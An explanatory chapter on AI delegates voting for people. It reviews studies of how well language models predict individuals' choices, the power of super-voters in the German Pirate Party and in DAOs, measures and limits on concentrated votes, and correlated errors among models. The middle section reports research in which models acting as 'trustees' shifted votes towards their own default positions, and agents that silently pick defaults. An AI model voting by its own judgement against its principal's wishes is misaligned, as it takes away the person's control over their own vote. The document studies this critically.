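The most elaborate method is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tried this in a 2024 study that became the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

The data came from a website that, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, showed visitors pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The researchers had 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. They fine-tuned six models on the choices of half of the people, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political leaning.

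The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77% of the time and GPT 3.5 Turbo 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also compared the models with what they call a *bundle rule*, which assumes that people always pick the proposal from the candidate on their own side. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that wasn't in his programme, the rule predicted 71% of the choices and every model predicted at least 80%. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. The models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education.

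These models are now long out of date. The study's design is a bigger limitation, because the models predicted each person's choices from a short profile, without having seen any of that person's earlier choices. The results show that such a profile carries more information than party loyalty alone, but they don't show what a delegate can learn from the person it represents.

### How well models predict one person's answers

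The most informative newer test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), starts from what each person has said. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers had GPT-4o predict each person's exact answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, without seeing those answers. They have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

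| What the model knew about the person | All 150 questions | 67 political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% | 62% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 67% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 69% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 71% |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *78%* |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so a profile of age, sex, race and politics added almost nothing. The interview was nine points better than the profile overall, but only five points better on political questions. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, overall accuracy fell only to 67.1%. (Three of the authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.)

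Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it then had to predict. A housing co-operative voting on its roof for the first time has no such answers to train on.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examined models built from more than 500 answers per person. As Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise the results, these models scored 74.8% across 19 new studies, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Models given only a person's demographics scored 74.6%, and models given no information about the person scored 73.4%. A score of 75% is therefore not evidence that a model has any information about the person. The correlation between the models' answers and those of the people they imitated was about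 0.2, which the paper compares to the correlation between height and intelligence. Kinzinger and Hartmann's own models reached a correlation of 0.59, probably in part because the answers they had to predict came from the same survey as the answers they had been given.

AI agents can match a group as a whole while matching some of its members poorly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that models can reproduce the average result of an experiment while revealing little about which people differ from the average. They point out that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the participants would not change the average. So even if a co-operative's agents produce the same vote totals as its members would have, some agents may still vote against their own members' wishes.

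*Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI choices were more consistent with human ones on simple majority ballots than on complex preferential ones. An agent that does well on yes-or-no questions may do worse at ranking a dozen statements, which agents on Habermolt have to do.

### Ask, abstain or guess

A two-hour interview still leaves most political questions unanswered. Park and colleagues used a model to check 200 of the interview transcripts and found that people had stated or implied their answers to only 26% of the political questions, and had stated them outright for 2%. An agent that votes on everything after such an interview is mostly guessing, and the person it represents can't tell which votes were guesses.

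*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes a useful distinction between missing facts and missing preferences. A policy rule or an order number is a fact for the agent to find out, but the choice between two acceptable refunds belongs to the user. Ana's agent can look up how long the roof will last, but it has to ask her whether she would pay double for it.

When an agent doesn't know a person's preference, it can ask, abstain or guess. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. An agent passes if it asks for the missing information, offers the user a choice, or explains that it can't proceed. It fails if it picks a default without saying so, or acts first and mentions its doubts afterwards.

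Guesses are a particular problem in voting because they tend to lean the same way. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) draw on an old distinction in political theory between representatives who vote as their constituents would and *trustees*, who vote for what they think is best for their constituents. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, vote in both ways for a hundred invented Americans, and also recorded each model's default position on every issue when it was given no voter to represent.

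When Claude Sonnet predicted how each person would vote on contested issues, 57% of the votes matched its default, compared with 72% when it acted as a trustee and voted for what it judged to be the person's long-term interest. The match rose by 11 to 20 points for the other three models. Across the models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Acting as a trustee has some advantages, since the models also moved towards expert opinion on issues like vaccination and carbon emissions, where experts largely agree. But an agent that doesn't know what Ana wants, and instead works out what would be good for her, is acting as a trustee without her permission.

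If there is time and the answer could change its vote, the agent should ask the principal, and abstain if it gets no reply. It should guess only if its *mandate*, what the principal has authorised it to do, includes guessing. The Cooperative AI Foundation account concedes that even a good prediction of someone's preference is a long way from a mandate to act on it.

Asking the principal about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating, so the agent needs a way to decide when to ask. Its stated confidence may be good enough for this. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 give a probability for each possible answer, and these were well *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. A principal could then let the agent vote when it is at least 80% sure and have it ask otherwise. But a well-calibrated agent isn't necessarily well informed. The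 model was just as well calibrated when it knew only people's demographics, but its probabilities were hardly more useful than the overall distribution of answers. With an 80% threshold, such an agent would ask most of the time.

### Judging a delegate by the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that an agent represents someone well in a discussion if it leads the group to an outcome as good for its members as the one they would have reached with the person there. They argue that testing whether the agent copies the person's behaviour is too strict, because much of what people write makes no difference to the decision, so the agent doesn't need to use the same words. The test can also be too lenient, because small differences may build up over several rounds of discussion.

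They tested this with data from British participants, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a common statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on the criticisms of 1,828 people, then had them write criticisms for people they had not seen before. When they replaced one person's criticism or everyone's, the revised statements were about as agreeable to the people replaced as the originals. (A model estimated how much they would agree, so nobody asked the participants.)

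Replacing one criticism made little difference to the statement, even when the replacement came from a weak model without fine-tuning. The researchers put this down to the mediator, which tended to ignore unusual criticisms. The result also shows a weakness in judging an agent by whether it leaves the group's outcome unchanged. If four of the five members of Ana's co-operative want the roof, the outcome will be the same however her agent votes, and in a city-wide vote almost any agent would meet the criterion.

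The formal definition can avoid this problem because it considers a set of decision procedures and takes the largest difference that the representative makes in any of them. If the set includes a procedure in which Ana's vote alone decides, her agent passes only if it votes as she would. For yes-or-no questions, the criterion then amounts to comparing votes, and the agent can word its arguments differently. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations and warn against using them as substitutes for human accountability.

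### A check with held-back answers

Anyone with an AI delegate can check how well its votes match their own. The person answers a set of questions, withholds some of the answers from the delegate, and has it predict those answers. Two weeks later she answers the same questions again to measure her own consistency, because the delegate can't be expected to match her more closely than she matches herself.

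Questions used to check a delegate's understanding should resemble the ones it will vote on, but shouldn't repeat information it already has. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that more or less repeated interview questions. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of interview-based predictions from 69.4% to 72.4%.

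Suppose Ana holds back her answers to 50 yes-or-no questions about the co-operative. These figures are invented:

| Compared with Ana's first answers | Matches out of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other members | 33 | 66% |
| Her delegate | 37 | 74% |
| Ana herself, two weeks later | 43 | 86% |

The delegate is 86% as consistent with Ana as she is with herself (74 ÷ 86), but copying the other members would score 77% (66 ÷ 86) without any knowledge of her. A better measure is how much of the gap between the other members and Ana herself the delegate closes, which is 40% ((74 − 66) ÷ (86 − 66)). By the same calculation, the interviews in Park and colleagues' test closed half of the gap, and interviews and survey answers together closed two thirds.

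Human delegates don't perfectly match the people they represent either. In the German Pirate Party, members and their delegates had agreed on 61% of earlier votes, compared with 51% for random pairs.

With only 50 questions, chance could move the delegate's 74% by about 12 points in either direction. The check will reveal a delegate that is badly wrong about Ana, but it can't distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one. Two hundred questions would halve the margin, but Ana may not want to answer that many. The co-operative could also pool the results for all its members, which would show how well the delegates do on average but not which ones are failing.

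The individual answers are more useful than the total. Suppose the delegate said it was at least 80% sure on 30 of the questions and got 27 of those right, but only 10 of the other 20. On those 20, it did no better than a coin toss. Ana should let it vote when it is that sure and have it ask her otherwise. (Its 90% on the first group is higher than her own 86%, but those are probably the easier questions, on which she would be more consistent too.)

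Next, she can look at the 13 questions the delegate got wrong. On four of them, she changed her own answer after two weeks, so she had no settled view to misrepresent. On the other nine, she gave the same answer both times and the delegate gave the opposite one. Even some of these may not be misrepresentation, because she may have answered without knowing enough. So she should read the relevant facts and answer those nine again, without seeing the delegate's reasons, which might sway her. If she changes her mind on two, seven clear errors remain.

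If five of the seven concern the monthly charge, the delegate has probably underestimated how much money matters to her. She can correct its instructions or decide financial questions herself. The next check is due whenever the company changes the underlying model. She will need new questions for it, because the delegate may by then have seen her answers to these.

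## Measuring and limiting the votes that popular delegates gather

A delegate can understand all its principals and still hold too many of their votes. In the roof vote, Clara needed only two delegations to control a majority. The German Pirate Party, which ran its internal votes on LiquidFeedback, provides the best record of what happens when thousands of people with one vote each can delegate.

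### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The system had 13,836 registered users, who cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations. Members used pseudonyms but could see one another's votes.

Most voters held no delegations, and a few, whom the researchers call *super-voters*, held a great many. Only 38 people ever had more than 100. Inequality in the number of delegations received rose over the period. Mutual delegation, where two members trust each other with different subjects, became rarer, and the network increasingly resembled a crowd around a few well-known people rather than groups of friends.

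Deseriis (2022) reports in *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?* that the top five delegates cast about a third of all votes in 2010. In 2011, super-voters cast up to half. Their share grew because fewer members voted in person while the delegations stayed in place.

The most popular delegate was Martin Haase, a linguistics professor with about 150 delegations. Only 673 members had delegated to anyone at that stage, so his delegations equalled more than a fifth of that number. He held no party office and didn't want one, because he liked his job.

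### Power held and power used

A large voting weight matters only if it can change a result. Kling and colleagues recounted every proposal using only the direct votes, and 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Delegations changed the other results, about 15%, or roughly 980 proposals.

This figure probably understates the influence of super-voters. In LiquidFeedback, a proposal needed a minimum number of supporters before it could go to a vote, and delegated votes counted towards that minimum. According to Deseriis, super-voters' support was critical at this stage, and Haase successfully introduced or backed dozens of proposals. A proposal that failed for lack of a super-voter's support never reached a vote, so it can't show up as a changed result. The comparison also doesn't show how people who delegated would have voted themselves.

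Kling and colleagues then distinguished two kinds of power. A delegate has *potential power* over a vote if the result depends on how they vote. They have *exercised power* if the result differs from what it would have been without them. Suppose a proposal has 60 votes for and 50 against, a simple majority decides, and a delegate with 20 votes has yet to vote. She has potential power, because the proposal passes 80 to 50 if she votes yes and fails 60 to 70 if she votes no. She exercises power only if she votes no, because the proposal would have passed without her.

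Delegates' potential power grew roughly in line with their voting weight, but the power they exercised grew much more slowly. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters "use their power wisely".

A reversal rate of one in three is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. A delegate who can decide a vote has two choices, and one of them matches what the others would have decided. A delegate who chose by coin toss would therefore reverse the result half the time. One who shared most members' opinions would reverse it less often, even without holding back.

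There is some better evidence of restraint. Members who received many delegations at some point were no keener on proposals than anyone else, but they became more likely to vote yes once they held the delegations. In a model fitted to the data, the chance of a yes vote is 69% for someone with a weight of one and 76% for someone with a weight of 100. The researchers suspect social pressure, because a no from someone with that many votes would sink the proposal and everybody would know who had cast it. They also credit members with choosing their delegates responsibly, and point out that delegates could lose their votes immediately. Haase told Deseriis that he had lost a significant number of delegations at least twice after unpopular decisions.

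Kling and colleagues nevertheless warn that there is "no reason to assume that this behaviour is stable". A super-voter who has sided with the majority for three years still has all their delegated votes, and can use them on a proposal they care strongly about. It is an open question whether anything like social pressure would restrain an AI delegate.

The super-voters' yes votes also weren't obviously a good thing. Members became more critical with experience, and the approval rate of their direct votes fell from 80% to below 50%. Most proposals needed a two-thirds majority, so hardly any would have passed on direct votes alone. With delegated votes included, approval settled at about 70%. The researchers think this saved the party from stagnation. A critic could say that the delegated votes passed proposals that the most experienced members had learned to reject.

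### What the quarrel did to participation

Super-voters became a bitter issue in the party. After a 2011 congress, members began to question whether the system was democratic, and Kling and colleagues report that many users became inactive.

The timing doesn't prove that the quarrel drove them away. The researchers counted users as inactive after 180 days without logging in, and the sharp drop came 180 days after the congress, for which members had been using the system to prepare proposals. The same drop would have appeared if members had lost interest after the congress, whatever they thought of Haase.

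Deseriis gives several other reasons for the decline. Votes in the system were not binding on the party, and keeping track of delegations was hard work. Most of the party's board refused to use the software. The Bavarian branch feared that the Berlin branch, which knew the software best, would use it to take over, and in May 2013 the Bavarians blocked a plan for a permanent online assembly. One board member asked why these delegates weren't on the board if members trusted them so much.

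The super-voters were part of a larger fight over who ran the party. They seem to have damaged the system's legitimacy more than its decisions, and an organisation can't restore legitimacy by showing that most results would have been the same without them.

### Measuring inequality and measuring power

The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally something is divided. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. For voting weights, it is the sum of the differences in votes between every pair of delegates, divided by the number of delegates times the total number of votes. If three delegates have 5, 4 and 1 votes, the differences are 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 8, so the coefficient is 8 ÷ (3 × 10), or about 0.27.

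The *Banzhaf index* measures a delegate's ability to decide a vote, which the Gini coefficient can't show. Of all the possible groups that include the delegate, it is the fraction that would win if their members all voted yes but would lose if that delegate left. The results are usually rescaled so that all the delegates' indices add up to 1.

With weights of 5, 4 and 1, a majority is at least six of the ten votes, and three groups can win:

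| Delegates voting yes | Votes | Delegates the group can't win without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 | both |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | both |
| 5, 4 and 1 | 10 | only the delegate with 5 |

The delegate with five votes is essential to three winning coalitions, and the other two are essential to one each. Their shares of power are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The delegate with four votes has no more power than the delegate with one, because either can form a majority with the largest delegate, and the two together can't win without it.

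Moving a single vote can change this completely:

| Votes held | Gini coefficient | Shares of power (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.07 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 0.27 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |

The Gini coefficient barely changes between the last two rows, but the largest delegate goes from needing an ally to deciding everything alone. Anyone monitoring a system of delegates should therefore check both the Gini coefficient and the largest delegate's power to decide votes.

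The Banzhaf index treats every group as equally likely, as if each delegate tossed a coin. Kling and colleagues found that it underestimated the potential power they had measured in the Pirate Party. If members voted by coin toss, approval would be about 50%, so a single delegate could rarely change the result of a vote that required two-thirds. Real members approved about 71% of proposals, which left many results close to the threshold. An index that assumed a lean towards yes and a shared opinion of each proposal fitted much better. An organisation with a record of past votes can instead count how often each delegate could have changed the result.

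Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, object that measures of the Banzhaf type are also hard to compute for large networks. They propose a delegate's *expected voting weight*, which allows for the fact that principals can step in and vote for themselves. If each person lets the delegation stand with probability *p*, then someone one step away from the delegate adds *p* votes on average, someone two steps away adds *p*², and so on. A single chain, however long, adds at most *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If people vote directly half the time, that is one vote. They conclude that transitive delegation naturally limits power, contrary to its reputation. (Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers.)

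That conclusion depends on how often people vote directly. If they do so only 5% of the time, a long chain can add as many as 19 votes to the delegate's own. The limit also applies only to chains, and a popular delegate can gather many votes without them. With 150 direct delegations and the same 5% rate, a delegate can expect to cast 143.5 votes (1 + 150 × 0.95).

### Concentration in DAOs

Online organisations run on blockchains, known as DAOs, provide newer and larger data sets. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power.

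Delegation often concentrated voting power further. In a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten delegated voters' share was more than five percentage points larger than that of the top ten direct voters. The widest gap was 19.5 points, in Gitcoin. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the gap was negligible, apparently because members seldom delegate.

In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) followed five DAOs up to June 2025. The Gini coefficient of voting power was above 0.94 in all five. In Compound, a lending service, 13 delegates held half of the delegated votes, and in Uniswap, an exchange, 16 held half. In ENS, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, one delegate held half.

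These figures are weaker evidence about liquid democracy than they seem, because votes in a DAO usually come with tokens. Anyone can buy more tokens, so a few people would hold most of the votes even if nobody delegated. In the ENS data, the delegate with the most supporters had 6,614, out of about 114,000 accounts that had named a delegate (many had named themselves). If each account had one vote regardless of its tokens, that delegate would hold about 6% of the votes, and it would take 21 delegates to reach half.

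Accounts also don't correspond to people, because one person can open many accounts and one account can hold the tokens of thousands of people. Pahari and colleagues found that trading exchanges hold over 10% of the tokens in circulation on average. Some DAOs make members lock up their tokens for months or years before they can vote, and many members hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them up and gets the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes in the DAO of Curve, another exchange. Convex's customers wanted income they could trade, so its share of the votes is little evidence that they trust its political judgement.

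A group of delegates may also be less independent than it looks. In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied Uniswap's most powerful voters from September 2020 to April 2022. Delegates affiliated with Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Uniswap, received thousands of times more delegated votes than otherwise similar voters, probably because most of the others received almost none. In the eleven final votes in which the investor took part, its affiliates voted against it once. Counting these delegates separately makes power look more dispersed than it is, and the same could happen with AI delegates that run on one model.

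The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on which delegates the researcher includes. Messias and Ide calculated a coefficient of 0.08 for the number of supporters per delegate in Uniswap, which is close to perfect equality, because most of the delegates were accounts that had named only themselves. Among delegates with more than one supporter, the coefficient was 0.71.

The pattern of choices therefore carries over to systems with one vote per person, but the vote totals do not. When people in DAOs do delegate, they tend to pick the same few well-known delegates, as members of the Pirate Party did.

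### Refusing votes or shrinking them

A cap on voting weight is the most direct remedy. If the Pirate Party had capped delegates at 100 votes, about fifty of the people who chose Haase would have lost their first choice only because others had chosen him earlier. With transitive delegation, a cap can also affect people who haven't changed their own delegations. If someone holding twenty votes tries to pass them to a delegate who has room for ten, the system has to refuse all twenty or decide which ones to accept.

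A determined group can still get around a cap. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) repeats an argument by LiquidFeedback's developers that members can always look up how their favourite delegate voted and vote the same way. The delegate would have as much influence as before, but the records would no longer show it. Copying takes effort on every vote, though, so a cap would presumably still remove the delegations of people who have stopped paying attention.

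A gentler method reduces a vote's weight each time someone passes it on. Boldi and colleagues introduced the rule in 2011, and *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) describes how each delegation multiplies the vote by a constant factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.8, a vote is worth 0.8 after one delegation, 0.64 after two and 0.512 after three. A factor of 1 gives ordinary liquid democracy, while a factor close to 0 makes delegated votes count for almost nothing. *Liquid FM* (2015), which applies the method to music recommendations, justifies it on the grounds that people trust their own delegate more than a stranger further along the chain.

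Decay uses the same arithmetic as expected voting weight but affects principals very differently. Expected weight is only a measurement, so Ana's vote still counts in full wherever it ends up. Under decay, nearly half of her vote disappears after three steps, perhaps because of delegations that other people made without telling her. Someone who votes directly then has almost twice her influence. This breaks the guarantee in *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, that delegation moves voting weight but never creates or destroys it.

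Decay also does little to limit super-voters. A delegate with 150 direct delegations would still have a weight of 121 (1 + 150 × 0.8). Worse, Ana could raise the weight of her vote from 0.512 to 0.8 by delegating straight to the person at the end of her chain. If many people did that, the chains would disappear and the most popular delegates would gain votes.

### Naming several delegates or splitting a vote

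Gölz and colleagues would rather ask principals to name more than one delegate. Anyone who trusts two people equally can name both, and the software gives the vote to one of them so that the largest voting weight any delegate holds stays as small as possible.

They analysed this with a model in which members join one at a time. Each new member delegates with a fixed probability and otherwise votes. Those who delegate choose at random from earlier members. Early members have an advantage even in this model, because everyone who later delegates to one of their followers also adds to their weight. If half of the members delegate and each names one person, the first member has an expected weight of about 11 in a group of 100 and about 113 in a group of 10,000.

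When members each name two possible delegates, the most votes any delegate holds is about log₂(ln *t*) plus a constant, where *t* is the number of members, so going from 100 members to 10,000 adds about one vote. Computer scientists see the same effect when assigning jobs to servers. Checking two servers at random and picking the less busy one spreads the load far more evenly than picking one at random.

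In simulations with up to 5,000 members, letting members name two possible delegates instead of one still did a great deal to limit the concentration of votes when members moderately preferred popular delegates. Allowing a third name added little. The method also helped when only some members named two people, and a simple rule that always picks the delegate with fewer votes did nearly as well as the best possible assignment.

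It stopped working when members strongly preferred popular delegates. At the highest setting, 99% of those delegating named the same person twice, and nearly all the votes went to one delegate. Gölz and colleagues consider this setting unrealistic. They couldn't check it against the Pirate Party's data because the party's privacy officer was unable to share them. Those data would have contained only single choices anyway.

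The drawback for the principal is that the software makes the final choice of delegate. Suppose Ana is happy with either Ben or Dev. Ben's chain leads to Clara, who already has two votes, so the software sends Ana's vote to Dev, who has one. Clara votes for the roof and Dev against it. The proposal fails, three to two, but would have passed if the software had picked Ben. The outcome depended on a rule meant only to balance voting weights, and Ana may not learn who her delegate was until afterwards. She can avoid this by naming only one person, so she gives up less freedom than under a cap.

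When votes can be split, the principal decides how to divide them. Ana, for example, could give half of her vote to Ben and half to Dev. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) describes how such fractions pass along chains of delegation, and adds a penalty for long chains. Most of the practical evidence comes from one organisation, 0x. It was the only DAO studied by Pahari and colleagues that let holders divide their votes among several delegates, and the only one in which delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones. But 0x may differ from the rest in other ways too, and dividing a million tokens is more natural than dividing one person's vote.

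If Ben and Dev disagree, Ana's two half-votes cancel out, as if she had abstained. Her vote can also end up divided among many people further along the chains, which makes it hard for her to hold any of them responsible. Gölz and colleagues reject splitting for this reason. In their simulations, splitting votes reduced the largest weight barely more than giving each whole vote to one of two named delegates.

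### Making popularity less visible

An organisation can also change how delegates are presented to members without restricting whom they choose. Tally, a website where members of several large DAOs look for delegates, sorts them by voting power by default. Messias and Ide argue that such lists make powerful delegates more powerful, because people tend to pick from the top. They would prefer software that matches members with delegates who share their interests, based on both groups' forum posts. They didn't test whether this would spread votes more evenly, and whoever writes the matching software would gain some of the influence over members' choices that the ranking has now.

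Li and Pournaras (2026) go further in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* and encrypt all delegations until voting closes. They simulated the effect with survey data from 222 people who had voted on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland. When nobody could see whom others had chosen, the largest delegate received 14% of the delegations, and the Gini coefficient among delegates was 0.34. When people could see others' choices and strongly followed the crowd, the figures were 64% and 0.73.

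The people of Aarau never delegated their votes, so Li and Pournaras chose how strongly simulated voters follow the crowd, which is what an organisation would most want to know. The 64% comes from the top of the range they consider plausible, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured this tendency in a real delegation network. Hiding the numbers also won't hide who is famous, and since the system publishes all delegations after each vote, people can follow the crowd next time.

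The design also protects against another danger of concentration, that a super-voter may fail to vote. In the simulation, when each person has named one delegate and the most popular 30% of delegates fail to vote, 30% of all ballots go uncounted. If people also name backups and fill in their own ballot as a last resort, the loss is under 3%, but many of them delegated so that they wouldn't have to fill in a ballot.

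Secrecy creates a more serious problem for principals. The delegates' own ballots are encrypted too, so Ana can't see how her delegate has voted until it is too late to take her vote back, which would leave her with only nominal control.

A housing co-operative could get part of the benefit without that loss by listing its delegates in a new random order for each member and leaving their voting weights off the list. Members could still choose anyone and look up how each delegate votes. The co-operative should publish the weights after every decision, along with how often each delegate could have changed the result. If one delegate could regularly change the result alone, the co-operative can invite members to name a second person they trust, and impose a cap only if a delegate still has a majority after that.

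## Counting AI delegates that run on the same model

Publishing voting weights would reveal nothing unusual in a co-operative where every member has their own AI delegate. Every weight would be one, the Gini coefficient would be zero, and the Banzhaf index would give all the delegates equal power. But if they all run on one model, a flaw in that model or any change the supplier makes to it can affect every vote at once.

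### Three hundred votes

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a measure that 5,200 of them oppose and 4,800 support. Six thousand of them use agents that run on the same model. The model makes the same error for 5% of these users, so their agents vote yes when they want to vote no. That changes 300 votes, and the measure passes by 5,100 to 4,900.

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the 6,000 users split like everyone else, 3,120 oppose the measure and 2,880 support it. A model that misread 5% of each group would record 156 opponents as supporters and 144 supporters as opponents. That also makes 300 errors, but they nearly cancel out, and the measure fails 5,188 to 4,812.

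Each vote that changes sides moves the lead by two, so the lead shifts by twice the share of voters whose delegates run on the model times the fraction of their votes that it flips. Here that is 2 × 60% × 5%, or six percentage points, more than the original lead of four. Many real votes are at least this close. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, examined 48 Swiss national referenda, eight of which had margins under three points.

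*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) makes the same point about electorates of simulated voters. Errors that lean one way within a group shift the overall result and can change the winner of a close election. Running the model several times and taking its most common answer doesn't help, because a mistake it makes every time will also be its most common answer.

A super-voter who cast 300 votes against the wishes of the people they represent would appear at the top of a list of voting weights. If 300 AI delegates running on the same model cast those votes instead, each person would find at most one odd vote in their own record and couldn't tell from it that 299 others had the same one.

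### The effective number of independent votes

Statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of similar voters provides. If *N* voters make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. A correlation of 0 means that one voter's error says nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always wrong together. With 1,000 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10. Adding voters hardly helps after that, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. A million voters with the same correlation are still worth only 10.

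The formula comes from the variance of the number of correct votes, which measures how much that number tends to swing from one question to the next. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the votes are independent, the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*). Correlation makes it 1 + (*N* − 1)*r* times as large, because each pair of voters now tends to be right or wrong together. The share of correct votes then swings as much as it would with only *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this to estimate how often a majority is right. Applied to 1,000 voters who are each right 60% of the time, its approximation gives:

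| Correlation of errors | Effective number of votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 74% |
| 0.39 | 2.6 | 63% |

So even a small correlation destroys most of the benefit that Condorcet's theorem promises to a large crowd.

The calculation assumes that every voter is equally accurate, that every pair of voters is equally correlated, and that each vote is either right or wrong. The last assumption is less of a problem for AI delegates than for voters in general, because a delegate's vote can count as right if its principal would have cast it.

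More seriously, the formula doesn't account for errors that consistently favor one side. Suppose that, on every question, the model in the example gives each user who opposes a measure an independent 9.6% chance of a wrong vote. The errors among these users are uncorrelated, so the formula shows no problem, yet about 300 votes move from no to yes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that the effective number describes average independence and doesn't identify the votes that could change a result. Anyone using the effective number should also check which side the errors favor.

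### How alike the models are

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

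Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Small panels of people were worth about four to six votes on this and two similar tasks, though Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from the pooled answers rather than following individual people.

The models' forecasts look even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models think alike, because two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

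Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when different companies made them.

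The evidence on open questions is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 questions with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study compared these scores with those of answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. Even answers that express different ideas about the same question have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

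Some convergence remains after this correction. Pairs of answers to the same question were two to three times as likely to exceed a similarity of 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. In the new data, 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Neither study collected human answers, so nobody knows whether people would have been much more original. The same doubt applies to the similarity scores of opinions on Habermolt.

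### Alike on questionnaires, less so on ballots

The evidence on political questions is mixed. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and all of them landed in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average. Leading models from different families had an average agreement score of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party.

Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of the 48 referenda and asked them to vote. Agreement with the left-wing parties fell sharply, and most models now agreed most with centrist parties. The models also differed considerably. In German, xAI's Grok voted yes on 6% of the measures and Meta's Llama on 65%. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have voted against change in general. Mistral voted yes on 17% in German but 82% in Romansh, though it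 often refused to answer in Romansh. A questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how similarly models will vote.

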